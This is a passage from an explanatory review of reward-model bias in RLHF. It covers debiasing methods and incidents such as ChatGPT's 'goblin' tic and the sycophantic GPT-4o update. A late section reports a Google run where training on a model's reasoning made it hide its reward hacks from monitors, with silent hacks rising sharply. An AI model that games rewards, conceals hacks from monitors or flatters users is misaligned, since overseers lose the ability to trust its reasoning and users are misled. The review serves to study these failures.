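Quality rose in every comparison with plain DPO, and the answers were shorter. The policy tests did not cover stereotypes or differences between groups, so they don't show whether the fairer scores on CrowS-Pairs would lead to a fairer policy.

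The gain in quality may also have little to do with fairness. Making the gaps more equal stops a model from becoming extremely confident about a few pairs, which could help by itself. With Llama 3, five fairness measures all gave length-adjusted win rates between 19.7% and 20.5%. Making the gaps too equal would also misrepresent the annotators' preferences. A 60 to 40 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41 points and a 95 to 5 preference to 2.94, but a perfectly fair allocation would give both the same gap. As α rose from 0 to 0.15, quality first improved and then declined.

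### Removing a named feature from the scores

A developer who already knows which feature biases the reward model can target it directly. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent. Mutual information also detects curved relationships that correlation can miss, such as a preference for medium-length answers over both short and long ones.

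Mutual information is hard to calculate for a neural network, so their method, DIR, estimates an upper limit. A small classifier looks at the reward model's internal representation of two responses and predicts, for example, which is longer. The reward model then trains on

Bradley-Terry loss + λ × [average of ln q(b_i | h_i) − average of ln q(b_j | h_i)].

Here h_i is the representation of pair i, b_i is its correct label, b_j is the label of a randomly chosen pair, and q is the classifier's probability. The bracket is large when the representation reveals which response is longer, so minimising it removes that information. The paper prints the bracket with a minus sign, which would make training increase that information instead. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the measured bias fell.

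The correlation between length and score on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Lamparth and colleagues showed that correlations pooled over prompts can also hide what happens within each prompt.

When Llama 3.1 8B was trained using PPO with a reward model that relied less on length, its responses to a benchmark of difficult prompts averaged 679 tokens, about 10% fewer than the baseline's 754. Average accuracy over nine tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. Most of that rise came from one trivia test, where accuracy went from 33% to 56%, while the other eight improved by an average of 0.9 percentage points. With a second starting model, average accuracy rose from 55.7% to 59.3%, and the gains were spread more evenly. Reducing the reward model's use of length therefore made responses shorter with no visible loss of quality.

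A cruder correction, subtracting 0.001 points per token from the reward, lowered average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the first model and raised it by 0.9 for the second. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found a similar contrast. The researchers used corrected reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on those pairs with DPO. Their method, which corrects the reward model as it scores, consistently improved the policies, while two existing corrections tended to lower win rates and MT-Bench scores. A reward model's benchmark accuracy did not predict which policies would be best.

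Li and colleagues also tested planted biases. When about 2% of the training pairs falsely favoured bold text or lists, an ordinary reward model preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR brought both close to 50%. To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to 40% of training examples, placing it in the preferred response in 70% of those. When the phrase then appeared in the worse response of each test pair, accuracy was 82.6% for the ordinary reward model and 88.6% for DIR.

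These two tests examined only the reward model, and neutral scores on matched pairs do not guarantee a neutral policy. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) trained policies against reward models trained with and without extra pairs that favoured formatting. Even training against the reward model without the extra pairs increased the policy's use of bold text and lists, so leaving those pairs out was not enough to prevent the bias. The good answers in the remaining data may have used more formatting, just as the good answers in the keyword experiments by Hahm and colleagues contained the word "AI" more often.

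*RewardExplainer* (2026) reduces the need to know the feature beforehand. It generates explanations of a reward model's choices, keeps those that seem unrelated to quality, and rewrites rejected responses to include the suspect feature. The reward model is then trained to still score the better response above the rewritten one. Because the rewriting adds the feature only to rejected responses, this training could teach the model to penalise it. Fein and colleagues found that kind of overcorrection in recent reward models that favour short answers.

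### Making scores independent of a sensitive category

*GUARD*, a 2025 workshop paper, applies the mutual-information idea to sensitive categories. An adversary learns to predict the category from the reward score, and the reward model learns to prevent this while still fitting the preferences. The resulting scores were nearly neutral on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes. The disparity between categories was also lower after PPO on HH-RLHF.

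That result is in the expected direction, but *GUARD*'s PPO stage also adds a curiosity bonus, which rewards exploration and is meant to preserve variety, so part of the effect could come from the bonus. Running PPO with neither change, each change alone, and both together would better separate their effects.

The method's effect also depends on what the category describes. If it describes the prompt, the adversary may partly be detecting an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores, and removing that offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If it describes harmful content in the response, making the scores completely independent of it would stop the reward model from scoring harmful responses lower. The method suits matched responses that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a person's gender.

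### How reward ensembles work

The corrections so far depend on a feature, a category or some account of fairness. An ensemble instead uses disagreement between several reward models as a sign of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four of five reward models give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give a good answer 1.5. Ranking the answers by mean score favours the bad one, 2 to 1.5. Ranking them by lowest score favours the good one, 1.5 to 1. Ranking them by the mean minus half the variance also favours the good one, 1.5 to 0, because the bad answer's scores have a variance of 4.

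Bradley-Terry training leaves each model's score level arbitrary for every prompt, so if the lowest score is used as the reward, a model whose scores happen to be 10 points lower than the rest would always supply it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this with a small extra loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Averaging the scores doesn't require this fix, because the arbitrary levels only add a constant to the mean for each prompt.

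Eisenstein and colleagues also tested how much the members of an ensemble need to differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their highest-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

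The researchers used the largest of these reward models, with 3 billion parameters, for best-of-N selection among summaries of Reddit posts. A still larger reward model judged the results. The selected summaries beat the original policy's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. The rule for combining the five scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

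With PPO, the judge's score sometimes fell while the policy's own objective improved. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Measured over-optimisation was greater with a second judge, an independent language model.

Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computation, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ensembles of small adapters need extra memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, including several output layers on one shared network and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. However, sharing a network reduces the kind of variety that helped in the T5 experiments.

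### Errors that every member shares

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors on which they differ. Suppose every model gives lists the same bonus of 0.3 points and also has its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging five models reduces the random part to 0.18, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.04. The shared bonus stays at 0.3, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a list by about 20.

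Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as an ensemble of reward models grows, the gold reward of its optimal policy approaches that of the policy optimal for the members' average reward. If that average is unbiased, the ensemble's policy does as well, in the limit, as one trained on the gold reward. If the average is biased, adding members only approximates it more precisely. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, but the constant in front can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 this is about 5 billion, so a developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many members are enough.

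Reward models built on one base model share whatever it learned in pretraining, such as the preferences for "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma. Combining reward models pretrained with different seeds does not fully remove shared biases if the corpus, design and preference data stay the same. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, PPO against such an ensemble raised the share of answers in list format to about 50%, although only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data had that format. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers.

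Penalising variance does not help in these cases, because the ensemble members agree. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well between close alternatives but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Hahm and colleagues tested three robust reward models, and the keyword still spread under the weight-averaged one, which fits this explanation.

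### A chi-squared penalty instead of KL

A different approach leaves the reward alone and changes how much the policy pays for moving. Under a KL penalty, the probability of a response can grow exponentially with its score. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak where the preference data say little, and propose the chi-squared divergence,

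χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

Using a Lagrange multiplier as before, the optimal policy for E[r] − β χ² satisfies

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = 1 + (r(x, y) − average reference score) / β,

as long as this is never negative. The change in probability is now linear in the score. If a feature has a share p in the reference policy and earns a bonus b, and nothing else in the reward varies, its new share is p + p(1 − p)b/β. This is the approximation that held only for small shifts under KL, but here it is exact until the share reaches 100%.

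| Share in the reference policy | Bonus divided by β | Share under KL | Share under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 23% | 19% |
| 10% | 5 | 94% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 96% | 1.1% |

The chi-squared penalty helps most with responses that are rare under the reference policy. A bias that is already common in that policy still grows in the same direction. Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty restrains rare improvements as much as rare errors.

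Chi-squared fits the problem because it measures how far reward errors carry over to a new policy. In their reward-shift analysis, Tang and colleagues bound the average error under the new policy by C√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error. If the reward model's training responses come from the reference policy, C² equals 1 + 2χ². Limiting chi-squared therefore limits the damage from errors that are small on average but large on a few rare responses.

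For practical training, Huang and colleagues combine chi-squared with KL, which keeps every probability above zero, and obtain a small change to DPO called χPO:

−log σ(β φ(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β φ(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))), with φ(z) = z + ln z.

Ordinary DPO uses φ(z) = ln z. χPO also clips the difference inside σ. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can make a response at most 1 + R/β times as likely as under the reference model, up to a constant factor. Under the KL penalty alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal 11 and about 22,026.

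Their main theorem bounds how much worse the trained policy can be than any chosen comparison policy. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, this bound shrinks in proportion to √(C²/n), where C² now describes how well the data cover the comparison policy. Known guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy that training might have produced. The new bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), about 22,000 when R is 5, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for choosing a sample size.

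The theorem assumes that the labels come from the true reward under the Bradley-Terry model. It protects against errors caused by limited data, but if annotators systematically favour flattery, then flattery is part of the true reward as the theorem defines it.

### Correlated proxies and occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar penalty from a different assumption. They require only that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. Outside that behaviour the proxy can be wrong by any amount. Let σ_p and σ_g be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and let D be the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½. Then

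gold gain / σ_g ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain / σ_p − √((1 − ρ²) D)].

To derive this bound, we shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then ρ times the gold reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average under the new policy is at most √D, so it contributes at most √(1 − ρ²)√D to the proxy gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy gain and dividing by ρ gives the bound.

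With ρ = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations and guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.44. Best-of-16 raises the proxy by 1.77, but the guaranteed minimum gold gain falls to 0.19, and at N = 64 it is negative. The resulting training objective is the proxy reward minus σ_p√(1 − ρ²) × √D, so the penalty should be stronger when the proxy is less reliable.

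The correlation is an average over all users' prompts, so the bound does not protect a small group for whom the reward model is badly wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare policies' occupancy measures, which are the distributions of situations and actions that the policies reach over time. In single-turn chat, this is equivalent to comparing their distributions of responses. In longer tasks, small changes at each step can add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, for example, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but produced very different glucose levels.

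The researchers trained each policy with five random seeds and reported the median gold reward at the best penalty strength. For chat, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward.

| Penalty | Chat | Insulin dosing, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
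| KL on occupancy | same as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | same as on actions | −47.6 |

In the chat task, using a penalty at all mattered far more than choosing between chi-squared and KL. Chi-squared scored 0.13 points higher than KL, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between seeds under KL, although results under chi-squared varied less. In the insulin task, the large difference came from basing the penalty on occupancy instead of actions. That change may matter more for language-model agents that take many steps than for chatbots. Choosing the best penalty strength required the gold reward, which a developer normally lacks. The scores also measure overall quality, so they don't show whether chi-squared reduces any particular bias.

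### What each method needs to know

| Method | What the developer needs in advance | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| DIR, from Li and colleagues | the biased feature, labelled in each pair | biases nobody has named |
| No-amplification penalty | a detector for the unwanted behaviour | the reference policy's own rate of it |
| *GUARD* | category labels | unequal treatment within a category |
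| Constrained reward training, from Choi and colleagues | group labels and a tolerance | inequality in the reference policy |
| *RewardExplainer* | a way to judge which explanations concern quality | biases that look like quality |
| Reward ensembles | several reward models, preferably with different base models | errors that the members share |
| Correlated-proxy penalty | an estimate of the proxy's correlation with gold reward | errors that affect few users |
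| Equal reward gaps, from Ouyang and colleagues | nothing about the bias | a bias that affects all gaps equally |
| Chi-squared penalty | nothing about the bias | biases common in the reference policy |

Preference matching needs yet another kind of knowledge, namely which prompts are matters of taste.

Distinguishing a bias from an improvement requires outside information, such as a labelled feature, a group label or a better judge, so methods that need no information about the bias cannot do it.

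A developer who has such information can check a correction before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply the covariance formula to responses sampled from the reference policy to estimate how ideal training would change any score. They typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Using a count of the unwanted behaviour as the score would let the developer predict how much a corrected reward amplifies that behaviour. The estimate is less stable at small β, where a few high-scoring samples dominate. In their experiments, PPO, GRPO and DPO gained substantially less reward than the ideal policy at the same KL divergence. The prediction is therefore better for comparing two rewards than for forecasting how often a trained policy will show the behaviour.

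## Reward biases observed in deployed models

OpenAI has published accounts of two reward biases that reached ChatGPT, and Google has published an account of one from a small training run. In the best-documented case, a reward for a playful writing style led several generations of models to mention goblins.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

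The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy used a standing instruction to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction explains part of the difference, since a model told to be playful will probably choose odder metaphors even without special training.

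To look for a cause in training, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning. They compared the scores of responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

This comparison is close to the one that the covariance theory requires, because it uses the policy's own responses and stays within a task. But it does not isolate the effect of the word, because responses with a goblin in them may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI does not report the size of the gap or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the creature words scoring higher in 16. If responses with and without those words were equally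 likely to score higher, and the datasets were independent, chance would produce at least 16 out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time.

### Spread to prompts without the reward

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. Staff tracked mentions during training and found that the rate without the instruction started much lower but rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it.

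The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this spread, because it is derived for each prompt separately. Without the Nerdy instruction, the bonus is zero, so under the formula the word stays as rare as it was before fine-tuning.

In a neural network, however, all prompts share the same parameters, so a training step that reinforces response y to prompt x also changes the probability of response y′ to another prompt x′. For a small step of plain gradient training,

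change in ln π(y′|x′) ≈ η × A × [∇ ln π(y|x) · ∇ ln π(y′|x′)],

where η is the learning rate, A is how far y scored above expectation, and each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the parameters. The product in brackets is large when the same parameters affect both responses in the same way. It is zero for any two different prompts if each prompt has its own parameters, as the derivation in effect assumes.

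A simple model shows how much this can matter even at the optimum. Suppose the network can only shift the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount s on every prompt. Let f be the share of the word's occurrences that fall on rewarded prompts, where the word earns a bonus b. A slightly larger s then adds reward in proportion to f × b and adds KL penalty in proportion to β × s. The two balance at

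s = f × b/β.

Judging from OpenAI's production figures, f is probably about two-thirds, although the mix of training prompts may have differed. If b/β is 3, a policy that treats each prompt separately makes the word 20 times as common under Nerdy and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, while the policy with one shared shift makes it 7.4 times as common everywhere.

The KL penalty does little to stop a reward bias from making a rare word more common, because a rare word contributes little to the divergence. Tripling the word's frequency from 1 to 3 in 10,000 responses adds only 0.00013 nats on the affected prompts.

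Real networks fall between these extremes. Their outputs can depend on whether the Nerdy instruction is present, so they could in principle learn to confine the habit to prompts that contain it. OpenAI's result is close to the fully shared case and agrees with the laboratory experiments in which a bias trained on job recommendations spread to films.

### From one model generation to the next

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as training data for later models, which gives habits a second way to spread. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded examples contain a verbal tic, and the model then produces the tic more often. Some of those outputs are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Staff also identified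 "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This reuse weakens the protection of a KL penalty. The reference policy for the next run is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it already has the habit, and a penalty for moving away from that policy helps preserve the habit. If three successive generations each made a rare word 2.75 times as common, the word would end up about 21 times as common, even though each run had moved only modestly from its own reference policy.

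OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. That drop is weak evidence that the model itself changed, because the Nerdy personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions and retiring it would cause a large fall by itself. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered them out of its training data.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the stopgap, an instruction in Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction suppresses the words without removing the learned tendency. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted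 to switch the instruction off.

The habit outlasted the product feature that had encouraged it. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's training also included the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how much of the rise in that model came from reused data. Training one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered would separate the two causes, but OpenAI made both changes together and has not reported such runs.

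### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to the balance between several rewards.

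OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

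OpenAI acknowledges that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The raters are also the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues would expect them to show the strongest preference for agreement if labellers share the user's mistakes. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately, but changes that look safe alone can combine badly. Suppose the original mix of rewards scores flattering answers 0.5 points below frank ones, and each of two changes raises the score of flattering answers by 0.3 points. With either change alone, flattering answers still score 0.2 points below frank ones, but with both they score 0.1 points above.

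| Changes included | Reward gap for flattery | Factor on the odds of flattery at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.5 | 0.007 |
| Either one | −0.2 | 0.14 |
| Both | +0.1 | 2.7 |

Training still reduces flattery if only one of the changes is made, but increases it if both are. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the weights or the gaps, but they show why testing changes one at a time can miss a reversal.

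The tests before launch did not detect the problem either. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they may have shared the new reward's bias towards models that had learned to please raters.

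Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update.

The rollout started on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

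In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Such tests cover only behaviours that someone has thought to measure. The goblins, which OpenAI noticed about seven months later, did not show up as a falling evaluation score.

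The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it replaced the whole model, so it does not show which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or a training run without the new reward signal. The goblin investigation provides stronger evidence for the mechanism because it compared the reward's scores for responses with and without the habit.

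### Training pressure on a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Google analysed a training run in which the reward depended directly on this reasoning, and measured the effect on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any production model, so it shows only what training on the reasoning can do. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

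If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks, the figures imply the following change for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |

On this reading, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% fall in hacking terms was much larger than the fall in open hacks, perhaps because the model used fewer such words when discussing each hack. A developer who monitored the reasoning for those words would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour got worse.

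A difference in reward could explain the direction of the change. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each hack it detects, and that it detects 90% of the hacks the model discusses but only 20% of silent ones, which the model doesn't mention. A silent hack then scores 0.7 points higher on average than an otherwise identical open one, so training favours silent hacks. An honest solution avoids the penalty, but it may be harder to find or may receive less of the main reward.

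Google also had a comparison run, which neither of OpenAI's accounts includes. In that otherwise similar run, the developers had hidden the reasoning from the training signal, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about hacking, although one pair of runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model. Developers have also accidentally exposed the reasoning of some released models to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that did so in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

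### The undisclosed penalty strength

None of OpenAI's three posts mentions a KL penalty, and neither does the passage Cheng quotes from Google's report. Readers cannot tell from these sources whether the runs used one or how strong it was.

Without that information, the odds rule can't show what a stronger penalty would have done. Suppose the 175% rise in "goblin" had come from a single run that reached its optimum. For a rare word, a factor of 2.75 means that b/β is about 1. A reward gap of 0.1 points at β = 0.1 would produce that rise, as would a gap of 0.01 at β = 0.01. In either case, doubling β would have cut the rise to 66%. But if the run had stopped long before its optimum, as the laboratory runs did, doubling a very small β might have changed almost nothing. The published figure also compares ChatGPT before and after a launch, rather than a policy with its reference policy, so even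 the ratio b/β is only a guess.

A stronger penalty would also have limited the changes that the developers wanted. They would need to repeat the run at several penalty strengths, measuring both the unwanted habit and the quality of the answers, to judge whether a stronger penalty would have been worthwhile.

These cases also do not show how common such biases are. Somebody noticed each one and a company chose to publish it, but there is no count of the rewards that developers checked and found harmless. Even the early evidence about goblins depended on one researcher asking colleagues to count two words. A strange word is easy to search for, and millions of users can notice flattery. But if a model gave slightly worse answers to people who write in a minority dialect, there would be no single word to count, and each user would see only their own answers. None of the accounts reports results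 by demographic group.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. This may make more systematic measurement possible, but applying the method to production models would require records of their training runs, which the developers hold.
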